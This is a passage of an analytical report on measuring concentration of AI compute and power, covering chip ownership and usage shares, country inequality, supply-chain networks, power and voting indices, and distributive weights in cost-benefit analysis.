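For Google and Meta, the difficulty is estimating what share of the parent company's chips its AI laboratory uses. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, part of which runs DeepMind's own models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between 32 and 67 percent of Google's working fleet. Its range for Meta's laboratory is wider, from 33 to 81 percent, and it calls the estimate "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". The smallest figure in the table, for SpaceXAI, also differs between sources, with a median of 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the announcement.

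The ranking also depends on what counts as a laboratory's compute. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this capacity in the total for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't pay for it. Adding the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models might increase OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

Compute shares are also ambiguous in a more basic way, because a large share of world compute can reflect a laboratory's lead in research, the number of people it serves, or both. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research, which helps it build its next model, and serving its products to around a billion people.

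According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the data cover only American laboratories so far because the research is still in progress, and the intended scope includes well-resourced Chinese developers.

Who uses compute can also change much faster than who owns it. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2024. Because SpaceX still owns the chips, the deal did not change any index of ownership.

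Use of AI compute is likely to become more concentrated if recent growth continues. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. This is not a forecast, since the two companies can't outgrow the world supply forever and capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

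### How unequal countries are

As of April 2025, the United States had roughly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China around 15 percent, according to an estimate that Bianchini and colleagues cite. Those two shares alone give an HHI between countries of 5,850, equivalent to fewer than two equal holders. The remaining tenth of computing power is spread across all other countries, where about four fifths of the world's people live. World compute has probably more than doubled since then, so the shares may have changed.

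These figures are difficult to check against Epoch AI's ownership data, which record the company that owns a chip, not the country it is in. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, so a country can host many chips that a foreign company controls. That country would rank high for chips by location but low by ownership.

The Top500 list of supercomputers gives a longer record. Bianchini and colleagues find that disparities have grown among the 56 countries in their panel. More countries now have a machine on the list, but a small group still has most of the capacity. The panel leaves out more than two thirds of the world's countries. Some of the measured increase in disparity may also come from countries joining the list, since a country's first small machine can raise the mean log deviation, a measure of inequality.

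The Top500 also misses most commercial AI compute. Owners choose whether to submit a machine, and a company gains little from taking a cluster off paying work to run the test. The test measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while AI mostly uses lower precision. The list ranks individual machines, so a cloud company with chips at dozens of sites never appears as one large holder.

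This makes the list more useful for public research machines than for the frontier. Even for research, the list is an imperfect guide to who is excluded. Bianchini and colleagues found that only about 1 percent of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using a supercomputer. Their method misses roughly a third of the papers that used one and deliberately excludes cloud services, but the finding still suggests that most AI research runs on less powerful equipment.

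### Ties between companies

Concentration can also arise from dependence, for instance if hundreds of companies rely on one supplier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* measures this with a network of business relationships. Its researchers begin with 36 providers of AI models, from OpenAI to Baidu. For every month since November 2022, their software searches Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then extracts each relationship between two organisations, such as an investment or a supply deal, from the more than 13,000 resulting documents.

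The researchers merge different names for the same company and drop organisations that appear fewer than three times. They count repeated reports of the same kind of tie between two companies only once per month. They checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. Every field they checked was correct in 45 of them, the deal's status was wrong in one, and they could no longer check the source for four.

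The next table covers established ties between companies. A company's share is its fraction of all ties, and the HHI uses a scale with a maximum of 10,000.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 200 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 540 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 360 | 28 |
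| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 260 | 38 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated part by every measure. A Gini of 0.881 is close to its maximum, but an HHI of 540 would be well below the European threshold of 1,000. The two measures differ because there are many very small holders, as in the Bittensor network.

The HHI is also low because every tie in a network has two ends. Since the shares must add up to 1, even a company that took part in every tie could have a share of at most half. It would be a complete monopolist, but the HHI would be little more than 2,500. For this reason alone, these figures are not comparable with merger thresholds.

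The network counts documented relationships regardless of size, so an order for 100,000 chips counts the same as an order for 100. It also counts a relationship again in each month that journalists mention it. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment tie in 48 months, a partnership in 47 and a supply tie in 39, for up to 134 entries from one pair of companies. Press attention therefore raises a company's share. The searches also favour American firms because they are in English and run from San Francisco. The researchers expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

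The paper also reports that concentration in the whole network is increasing. Between December 2022 and June 2026, the Gini, the share of the top 10 percent and the inverse of the HHI (1/HHI) all rose overall, although the Gini and the top share fell during the first year. But a rise in 1/HHI indicates lower concentration, unlike a rise in the other two measures. 1/HHI is the effective number of companies, and by the paper's definition, a higher value means that ties are more evenly distributed.

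Both results can be correct. Suppose a network has five companies with 20 ties each, and fifty start-ups then join with one tie each. The Gini rises from 0 to 0.58 because most companies now have far fewer ties than the leaders. The HHI falls from 2,000 to 911, and the effective number rises from 5 to 11, because each leader's share of ties shrinks. The number of companies in the real network grew throughout the period, so something similar probably happened there.

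Concentration can still be said to have risen in a relative sense if the number of companies grew faster than the effective number (1/HHI), because the leaders then became more dominant compared with a network in which every company had the same number of ties. But 1/HHI rose, so the leaders' combined weight, as the HHI measures it, fell. A government should therefore not treat this trend as evidence that companies have fewer alternatives than before. The trend also describes the whole network, not just the part that deals with compute.

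### How far open models trail the frontier

Shares of capability are hard to define. If one model can solve a difficult problem and ten others cannot, adding up their scores does not show how much of the total capability each developer holds. Researchers therefore tend to measure the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026, the best open-weights models, which anyone can download, have performed about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier. This gap is slightly larger than when Epoch AI last measured it in October 2025.

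This short lag does not show that capability is widely dispersed. It would be the same if a single company released every competitive open model, and it would lengthen if that company stopped. The lag also does not measure the gap in what the models can do, because if progress were twice as fast, a four-month lag would mean twice as large a difference in capability.

Running open-weights models also takes compute. The big cloud companies all offer these models on their own servers. A small firm that uses one this way can switch providers more easily than a customer of a closed model can, but it still rents compute, often from one of the five largest chip owners.

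In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much computation as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. This was one of the largest known training runs at the time. Many organisations could now repeat it, since 16,000 H100s are only 0.1 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. They would still be far behind the leading laboratories, which each now use hundreds of thousands or millions of chips. Growth in compute therefore gives more organisations access to older capabilities while keeping the newest ones with the largest users.

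A lag of about four months is encouraging for people who want the benefits of AI to spread. For people worried about catastrophic misuse, it limits what staged access can achieve. If a developer reserves a dangerous capability for defenders, those defenders may have only about four months before an open model matches it. Even that estimate is uncertain, because open models might catch up faster or more slowly in a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, than they do overall.

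### The measurements side by side

The HHI figures for ownership, use and countries are rough calculations from the published shares.

| Object | Index | Value | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership by company | Share of top five | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | End of 2025 | Inferred from sales and analysts' estimates |
| Chip ownership by company | HHI | 1,150–1,620 | End of 2025 | Exact shares of three of the five are missing |
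| Compute use by leading laboratories | Share of five laboratories | About 38% | End of 2025 | Rough estimates for Google and Meta, and no Chinese laboratories |
| Compute use by all users | HHI | 330–700 | End of 2025 | Most users are unidentified |
| AI supercomputing by country | Largest shares | United States 75%, China 15% | April 2025 | Old for a stock that grows this fast |
| AI supercomputing by country | HHI | At least 5,850 | April 2025 | Does not show who controls chips abroad |
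| Company ties in compute and hardware | Gini and HHI | 0.881 and 540 | November 2022 to October 2026 | Counts documented ties, not chips |
| Frontier capability | Lag of open-weights models | Four months | January to May 2026 | Does not count developers or measure the gap in ability |

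## Can control over AI be measured directly?

Chip ownership can understate or overstate control over AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, is not a large chip owner, but none of the large owners could expand for long without it. SpaceX owns chips at the Colossus 1 data centre but cannot use them while Anthropic rents the site. The law also limits what owners can do. In October 2025, Britain's competition authority designated Google, the largest chip owner, as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the authority to consider stricter rules for Google's AI search features.

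An actor's share of chips measures a resource it holds, whereas measuring its control means finding out what it can get others to do and how easily they can refuse.

### Power between two actors

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition in political science, in which one actor has influence over another if the first actor's wishes change what the second does, or is inclined to do, in the direction the first prefers. Power in this sense is always a relation between two actors. A cloud company may be able to dictate terms to a start-up but have little power over a government, so Kim and colleagues think it futile to look for one number that measures the company's power over everybody.

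They propose describing each relationship along six dimensions, most of which come from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The table applies these dimensions to an invented case in which a university runs its AI research on one company's cloud.

| Dimension | What it records | The cloud company's power over the university |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company could draw on | Chips, software, money |
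| Means | Ways of using those resources to influence the university | Free credits, prices, terms of use, suspension of accounts |
| Scope | The parts of the university's behaviour that this can affect | Choice of projects, software that students learn |
| Degree | The change in the probability of each action | Credits raise the chance that a new laboratory builds on the company's software from 30 to 80 percent |
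| Cost to the company | What it costs to exert the influence | Little, if the credits use chips that would otherwise be idle |
| Cost to the university | What it costs to resist | Money, staff time and months of delay |

The last dimension needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues describe it in their text as the cost of complying, but in a diagram as the cost of refusing. An index should record both costs because they have opposite effects: a high cost of complying makes a university more likely to resist, while a high cost of refusing makes it more likely to give in.

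Refusal can be very expensive. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes what a public service may have to do to leave its cloud provider: rewrite applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that handle logins and monitoring, rebuild customised models and retrain staff. Owning the hardware removes only some of this dependence, because the owner may still need a supplier's software and updates.

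The university also has some power over the company. It trains the researchers the company wants to hire, and its academics review papers and help set scientific priorities. Each pair therefore needs two records, one for each party's power over the other.

Now suppose a public programme gives the university access to a government-owned machine. The company still has all its chips and can offer the same credits, but the university loses less by refusing them. The credits might now raise the chance that it chooses the company's software only from 30 to 50 percent. The company's power has fallen, although an index of chip ownership would barely change. If the programme had instead given the university vouchers for the same company's cloud, the university would have just as much compute but would probably find it harder to leave the company.

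### From design to scores

Kim and colleagues have not calculated the index, and nobody appears to have published scores for it since. They suggest starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. That gives 12 relationships, counting each direction separately. But treating the technology sector as one actor would hide the effect of a cap that moved chips from the largest companies to start-ups. They mention the option of dividing the sector into ten actors, which would raise the number of relationships to 156 and the number of entries to at least 936.

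They recommend filling these in with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's replies between rounds, until the answers settle. The experts stay anonymous, which matters more than usual here because some of them will have power over others. For example, an academic whose laboratory depends on a company's credits might not want to contradict that company's representative openly.

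*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that a large expert panel is feasible. It used the Delphi method with 272 experts, and one of the risks it covers is the centralisation of power. But expert comments can confuse power with resources. In one comment in the study, an expert called it "fairly conclusive" that the ten largest companies now make up 38 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Market value is a base of power, and Kim and colleagues list reducing power to such resources among the common mistakes in measuring power.

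Later work has measured related things. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) reports pilot scores for AI providers on participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. These scores measure how far a provider lets the people it affects shape its decisions. A provider could score well on all four while its customers had no practical way to leave. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and found that they largely don't measure how feasible it is to leave.

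Even a completed index would not show which policy is best. Kim and colleagues don't aim for equal power, since they think governments, for example, should have more power than companies to set rules. A smaller disparity is an improvement only if the larger one was undesirable.

### Setting the indicator weights

Combining six dimensions into one score requires indicator weights. The usual guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD prepared with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) for indices that rank countries. It sets out ten steps, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. Weighting is part of the sixth step, and Kim and colleagues have completed only the first.

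The simplest choice is to give every indicator the same weight. This still involves a judgement, because each dimension's share of the score depends on how many indicators describe it. If an index has six indicators of a company's resources and one indicator of the cost of leaving that company, equal weights give resources 86 percent of the score. Data on resources are much easier to find, so this imbalance could easily happen by accident.

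Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for instance, gives more weight to indicators that rise and fall together. JRC's *Step 5*, a set of training slides, shows the effect on the European Skills Index, which has three parts. With equal weights, the part that measures how well people's skills match their jobs had a correlation of 0.64 with the overall index, against about 0.8 for the other two. With statistical weights, its correlation fell to 0.52 and the other two correlations rose. According to the slides, this method "punishes" indicators that correlate poorly with the rest, even though they may be important.

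A statistical method might give the cost of leaving a supplier a very low weight, because that cost may have little to do with the supplier's size. This would be a serious flaw in an index of power, because the cost of leaving is one of the few indicators that distinguish power from ownership.

The weights can also come from experts. In the budget allocation method, each member of a panel divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. The result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose experts from cloud companies would give 10 out of 100 points to the cost of leaving, and experts from universities would give it 50. A panel with eight company experts and two university experts would give it an average of 18 points, while an evenly split panel would give it 30.

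Whatever the source of the weights, adding up the indicators lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises index builders to consider whether to allow this. Suppose one company scores 90 out of 100 for its resources and 10 for how hard it is to refuse, while another scores 50 on both. With equal weights, both average 50, even though the first company's customers can easily leave. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root gives 30 for the first company and 50 for the second. These results are more plausible, but the method still assumes that a point for resources is comparable with a point for difficulty of refusal.

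Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions of power may have no common unit, so they plan to publish separate numbers for each dimension, with a written explanation. The HHI avoids this problem because all its shares are of the same thing. Tran similarly objects to single scores for national AI sovereignty because technical capability cannot stand in for public accountability.

Rescaling creates another difficulty. The pocket guide describes a common method that sets the lowest value of each indicator to 0 and the highest to 100. If Google's roughly five million H100-equivalents count as 100, a public programme that provides 10,000 adds 0.2 points to the recipient's score. A cap that halved Google's fleet could raise every other owner's score even if none of them gained any chips.

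### Voting power

When control depends on votes, power can be calculated exactly. Suppose three universities pool their chips and vote on which projects to run. They have 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, in proportion to the chips they contributed, and a decision needs 51 percent.

A member is critical to a winning combination of voters if the combination would lose without it. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power as its share of all these critical positions. Three combinations can win here: the first university with the second, the first with the third, and all three together. The first university is critical in all three, and each of the others is critical in one. That makes five critical positions, so their Banzhaf power is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The university with 49 percent of the chips has the same voting power as the one with 1 percent.

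The Shapley-Shubik index is instead based on every possible order in which the members could join a combination one at a time. A member's score is the share of orders in which its arrival turns the combination into a winning one. Of the six possible orders, the first university is decisive in four and each of the others in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Neither index depends on what the members want. If the two largest universities always vote together, the third will never affect a decision, although its score on both indices is above zero.

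Small changes in the voting threshold or in shares can greatly change who has power. If the threshold rises from 51 to 52 percent, the third university loses all its power and the other two have half each. If the threshold stays at 51 percent but the second university transfers one percentage point to the first, the first controls every decision, although the HHI of their shares rises only from 4,902 to 4,906.

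The same method can be used to measure the effect of a policy. Suppose the five companies from the earlier example, with 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of a country's chips, formed a consortium with the 51 percent rule. The largest would have 50 percent of the Banzhaf power, and the companies with 25 and 15 percent of the chips would have a sixth each. If a policy then moved 10 percent of the country's chips from the largest company to a public programme with its own vote, the largest company's power would fall to about 34 percent.

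These indices suit only bodies that vote, such as a shared compute consortium or a company's shareholders. Even within a company, influence may have little to do with votes. When ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, bought about 11 percent of the French AI developer Mistral, it also gained a seat on a committee that advises on strategy, which a voting index would not count.

### Centrality and chokepoints

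A company can also gain power from its position in a network of suppliers and customers. Centrality measures are meant to measure this, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* calculates several for its network of documented business ties. Google has the most ties and the highest betweenness, which measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest chain of ties between two others. OpenAI has the highest PageRank, which gives a high score to organisations with links from other high-scoring organisations. Nvidia reaches 1,817 organisations within two steps, more than any other organisation.

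None of these is a direct measure of control. When the researchers include only supply ties, Nvidia ranks eighth on PageRank among the fifteen organisations with the most ties, behind the data-storage company Snowflake. Yet Snowflake is very unlikely to have more control over the supply of AI than Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips.

A chokepoint is a supplier whose customers cannot easily replace it. For example, one company might make the lenses for a chip-making machine and sell them to the machine's only manufacturer, which supplies a factory that makes chips for five designers. The lens maker would have only one tie and a betweenness of zero, because it is at the end of the chain, but if it closed, all chip production would eventually stop.

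SpringRank, which the supply-chain researchers also use, ranks organisations by how far upstream they are in the supply network. It would put the lens maker first. Being upstream does not make a supplier hard to replace, however. In the real network, TSMC comes first, as it might in a ranking of chokepoints, but the top six also include Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which all offer computing infrastructure and can partly substitute for one another. The United States comes last because the ranking covers only supply, where governments are mostly customers, and leaves out its power to block chip exports.

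The researchers also look for chokepoints by using an algorithm to divide the network into communities of closely connected organisations, then counting each organisation's neighbours in other communities. In the compute part of the network, Nvidia has 165 such neighbours and AMD, its main rival in AI chips, has 48. TSMC has only 27, although both companies depend on it to manufacture their chips.

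A better test would be to estimate what customers would lose without a supplier. If a company provides 60 percent of a component and its rivals could add another 15 percentage points within a year, the shortfall after a year would be 45 percent. Repeating the estimate for three years would show whether the chokepoint lasts. These estimates require data on spare capacity and contracts, which press reports rarely contain.

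### Availability, quality and quantity of agents

Control over AI may also depend on what people can delegate to it. Sharp and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of unequal access to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals and carry out tasks with little supervision.

- Availability is whether somebody can use an agent at all. It depends on whether one is on offer and legal where they live, and also on its price, its languages and the skill it demands.
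- Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, behavioural tendencies and ability to use other software. An agent that can only give advice is worth less than one that can also make a booking or file a form.
- Quantity is the number of agents somebody can run at once. A company with a thousand agents can pursue many approaches to a problem in parallel.

Access to AI can be equal on one dimension and very unequal on another. Giving every citizen a free agent would equalise availability, but companies could still have better agents and far more of them. Quantity can sometimes compensate for quality, since several limited agents may outperform a single advanced one, but adding more brings little benefit if they are too similar.

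Sharp and colleagues say that researchers still need robust metrics for all three. Their suggested indicators include the use of agents by income group and region, and the gap between free and paid agents on standard tests. They also suggest controlled contests between agents of different quality. Suppose a tenant's free agent negotiates rent with a landlord's paid one, and the tenant pays $80 a month more than they would have with an agent as good as the landlord's. That difference would measure how much the better agent changes another person's outcome, which is close to what Kim and colleagues mean by the degree of power.

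### Measuring the effect of a policy

A government that wants to evaluate a policy after a year or two needs a measure that responds within that time and that companies can't easily manipulate.

| Measure | Could it register a policy within two years? | How somebody could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Power between pairs | Yes, if a panel has recorded the situation beforehand | Lobby for favourable indicators, or give strategic answers on the panel |
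| Voting power | Immediately, if the votes or rules change | Make private voting pacts, or take decisions outside the vote |
| Centrality | Within months, if the press reports the new ties | Announce many minor partnerships |
| Chokepoints | Only if new suppliers can start production quickly | Overstate rivals' spare capacity |
| Availability of agents | Yes, with annual surveys | Count accounts that nobody uses |
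| Quality of agents | Yes, with repeated tests | Tune the free agent to the test |
| Quantity of agents | Yes, if providers share usage data | Count agents that do trivial work |

Centrality responds quickly but is noisy. About 80 percent of the ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* appear in only one document in a given month, so missing a single article can remove a tie. Counting ties also ignores uncertainty about the terms of widely reported deals. In February 2026, 31 documents covered Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, but some described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion and others a deal of roughly $20 billion that was still under negotiation. Private contracts, which may create the strongest dependence, are missing from the data.

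The results of agent quality tests can depend on who designs and runs them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that whoever designs a benchmark decides which capabilities to measure, how to weight them and when to retire the test. Many of the organisations that run these tests receive funding or access from the companies they assess. To test whether a free public agent was good enough, a government would need independent testers and tasks that providers had not seen.

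Indices can improve behaviour. Kim and colleagues note that AI developers became more transparent, on average, after researchers began scoring them in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But a company can publish a document without giving up any control. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some indicators are only rough proxies. Their example is the number of press releases as a measure of influence over the political agenda, and that number would be very easy to inflate.

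For a compute programme, it may be more practical to measure one part of power well than to wait for a complete index. Before the programme starts, a government could ask a sample of universities to move a typical AI workload to another provider, and record the cost and how many weeks it takes. It could repeat the exercise two years later and compare the change with the change at universities outside the programme, since moving may become easier everywhere. This would be a new application of Kim and colleagues' framework, not an established method. Providers could still game the test by making the test workload easy to move and everything else difficult, so the government should choose the workloads itself and keep them secret until the trial begins.

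## Where do distributive weights come from?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts every dollar equally, whoever gains or loses it. The usual alternative gives more weight to dollars that go to poorer people. More radical schemes give weight only to the worst-off person, or only to people below some minimum.

### The case for counting dollars equally

Economists usually justify the plain sum with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off. If a policy gives shareholders $100 and costs bus drivers $60, the shareholders could pay the drivers $60 and keep $40.

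People who defend this test argue that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poor people, because they can target income directly. A policy that takes money from someone with twice the median income and gives part of it to someone with half the median would pass a test that uses the standard weights derived below, even if 85 cents of every dollar were wasted. Taxes waste much less. *Circular A-94* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guide to how American agencies should analyze public spending, gives 25 cents as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost to the economy of raising a dollar in tax. If a government could help the same person with a tax credit, that would be the better choice.

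However, the compensation is often not paid. The test requires only that the shareholders could pay the drivers, not that they do. When OMB revised its guidance for regulators, some commenters asked it to keep using the Kaldor-Hicks test. In its published response, OMB (2023) cited a group of economists who thought the test could be incoherent for harms in the distant future, because compensation that is never paid does little for the victims. Another commenter pointed out that agencies already depart from the test by valuing a reduction in the risk of death at the same amount for everybody, although richer people would pay more for it.

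The case for the plain sum is therefore strongest when a government actually adjusts its taxes. If it will pay the drivers, an analyst can include the payment as part of the policy, and the drivers no longer lose. If it won't, the fact that taxes would be a better tool is little reason to ignore who bears the loss.

### Deriving the standard weight

The standard weight follows from an assumption about how much people get out of their income. Let $u(y)$ be the wellbeing, or utility, of a person with income $y$. Economists commonly assume that

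$$u(y) = \frac{y^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

or $u(y) = \ln y$ when $\eta = 1$. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this curve, $y^{-\eta}$. Dividing the slope at a person's income by the slope at a reference income, usually the median, gives the weight:

$$w(y) = \left(\frac{y_{\text{ref}}}{y}\right)^{\eta}$$

The elasticity, $\eta$, is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 percent. At $\eta = 0$, everybody has a weight of 1, which gives the plain sum. At $\eta = 1.4$, a person with half the reference income has a weight of $2^{1.4}$, or 2.64, and a person with twice the reference income has a weight of 0.38. A dollar for the poorer person then counts about seven times as much as a dollar for the richer one.

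A hypothetical coin toss helps to judge which values of $\eta$ are plausible. Suppose tails would permanently halve a person's income. The last column of the table shows the factor by which heads would have to multiply that income for the person to accept the toss.

| η | Weight at a tenth of the reference income | Weight at half | Weight at twice | Heads must multiply income by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
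| 1.0 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 2.30 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 25 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 1.6 | 40 | 3.03 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 4.00 | 0.25 | No amount is enough |

The choice of $\eta$ affects the weights on very poor people far more than those on moderately poor people. Raising $\eta$ from 1.2 to 2.0 less than doubles the weight at half the reference income, but increases the weight at a tenth of it about sixfold.

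The formula gives the value of one extra dollar, so it overstates large gains to poor people. Suppose the reference income is $40,000 and somebody with $20,000 receives another $10,000. Multiplying the gain by 2.64, the weight at $20,000, gives $26,400. But the weight falls as the person's income rises, reaching 1.50 at $30,000. Adding up the value of each successive dollar gives about $19,800. For large losses, the formula understates the harm.

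### How economists estimate η

Nobody can observe utility directly, so economists infer $\eta$ from what people do and say. OMB drew on five kinds of evidence:

- how much people will give up to avoid financial risk
- how they spread their spending over time
- how their working hours respond to changes in pay
- how reported wellbeing changes with income
- how much more people will pay for a lower risk of death as their incomes rise.

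OMB started from Acland and Greenberg's collection of studies, removed duplicates and added three estimates based on the risk of death. The final set of 1,636 estimates from 158 studies gave a value of 1.37, which OMB rounded to 1.4. Using only American studies would have given 1.42.

OMB calls the result robust, but the three estimates based on the risk of death have a surprisingly large effect on it. Without them, the figure would be 1.50. Acland and Greenberg's own main estimate, 1.6, also leaves out that evidence, but it includes a survey of experts and the tax rates that governments choose. OMB wanted to know how much people value money, so it excluded both of these sources because they may reflect views about what is fair. Restricting Acland and Greenberg's data to studies of individuals or households raises the estimate to 1.8. Equitable Growth gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0, so an analyst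 should at least check whether a policy's ranking changes within that range.

Most of this evidence shows how people value their own money in different circumstances. Using it to compare two people also requires assuming that they would benefit equally from the same income. Some of OMB's commenters called such comparisons impossible or meaningless. OMB replied that similarity should be assumed unless there is evidence against it. Daniel Acland, one of the economists who commented, added that only the averages of large groups need to be alike, because cost-benefit analysis adds up effects within each group.

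This defence is reasonable when the groups differ mainly in income, but weaker when one group has greater needs. A disabled person with high care costs may benefit more from an extra dollar than someone else with the same income. A medical student may have a very low income this year and a high one for the rest of her life. OMB accepts that the value of a dollar depends on more than income, and that lifetime income would often be a better measure than annual income. It uses annual income because that is what most datasets contain.

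### Official practice in the United States and Britain

The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, OMB's guide to analyzing regulations, allowed agencies to use these weights and estimated $\eta$ at 1.4. Circular A-94 set out the same method for public investments, such as a government supercomputer. An agency calculates the net benefit to each income group in ordinary dollars, multiplies each figure by the weight for that group's median income after taxes and transfers, and adds up the results. The method was optional, and an agency could present the weighted total as its main estimate or alongside a conventional one.

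Economists disagreed about the proposal. Some commenters thought it brought American practice into line with modern research, but Blomquist argued in *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review for OMB, that the main estimate should use conventional market values. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB kept the weights in the final version. According to Equitable Growth, the Trump administration rescinded the revisions to Circular A-4 in 2025.

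The British Treasury's guide, the Green Book, has a longer history of weighting. *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023) quotes the 2003 edition, under which analysts should in principle weight every cost and benefit by the relative prosperity of the people it affects. By 2023 the British government was using an elasticity of 1.3, according to a comment on OMB's draft, which gives a person with half the median income a weight of 2.46. Because the Treasury revises the Green Book, analysts should use the figure in the current edition.

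Circular A-94 also warns against adjusting for income twice. Suppose a person with the median income would pay $100 for a safety measure, and a person with half that income would pay $40. An agency that values the measure at $100 for both has already given the poorer person's benefit a weight of 2.5. If it then multiplies by the income weight of 2.64, the benefit counts as $264. An agency can use one average value for everybody or apply income weights to what each group would pay, but it should not do both.

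### Rival rules, applied to three people

The standard weights are utilitarian, because they come from adding up everybody's utility:

$$W = \sum_i u(y_i)$$

They favour poor people only because money does more for them. A unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever has it. Prioritarians disagree, and Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, has developed their view in most detail for policy analysis. In its basic form, the rule is

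$$W = \sum_i g(u(y_i))$$

where $g$ is a function that always rises but flattens out as wellbeing increases. The weight on a dollar is then $g'(u(y)) \times u'(y)$, so a prioritarian applies one adjustment for what money does and another for how well off the person already is. Layard and Oparina's British survey suggests that many people share this view.

The economist Anthony Atkinson started from a different question. What income, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual, unequal distribution? This is the equally-distributed equivalent. For $n$ people and a parameter $\varepsilon$ that sets how much inequality matters, it is

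$$y_{\text{EDE}} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When $\varepsilon = 1$, it is the geometric mean of the incomes. The Atkinson index is the fraction of average income, $\mu$, that society could give up in exchange for perfect equality and be no worse off:

$$A = 1 - \frac{y_{\text{EDE}}}{\mu}$$

Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off person, so that $W = \min_i u(y_i)$. A sufficiency rule considers only people below a threshold $z$. One version tries to minimise their total shortfall:

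$$S = \sum_i \max(0,\ z - y_i)$$

Suppose three people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000. Policy A gives $10,000 to the richest, policy B gives $6,000 to the person in the middle, and policy C gives $2,000 to the poorest. Nobody loses anything, and the government can afford only one policy. The table uses 1.4 for both $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$. For the prioritarian rule, $g$ is the logarithm and wellbeing is set to zero at an income of $5,000.

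| Rule | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of gains | $10,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | A |
| Utilitarian gain, in dollars at the median | $3,490 | $5,440 | $4,940 | B |
| Prioritarian gain, times 100 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | C |
| Equally-distributed equivalent | $38,620 | $39,240 | $39,080 | B |
| Lowest income (maximin) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | C |
| Shortfall below $25,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | C |

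The utilitarian rule ranks B above C because B gives away three times as much money, which just makes up for the higher weight on the poorest person. The prioritarian rule reverses the order, but that result depends on where wellbeing is set to zero. If the zero point were an income of $100 instead of $5,000, all three people would be far above it, their levels of wellbeing would look more alike, and the rule would rank B above C. A prioritarian therefore has to defend a zero point as well as a function, and neither can come from data on how people spend their money.

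If $\varepsilon$ equals $\eta$, the equally-distributed equivalent always ranks policies in the same order as the utilitarian rule, since both add up the same function of income, but the Atkinson index can rank them differently. Without any policy the index is 0.20, which means that these three people could reach the same welfare with about a fifth less total income if it were shared equally. Policy A raises the index to 0.23, and C reduces it to 0.17. A government that minimised the index would choose C, and would rather do nothing than adopt A, although A makes one person better off and nobody worse off. The equally-distributed equivalent is the better guide for comparing policies because it takes into account total income as well as its distribution.

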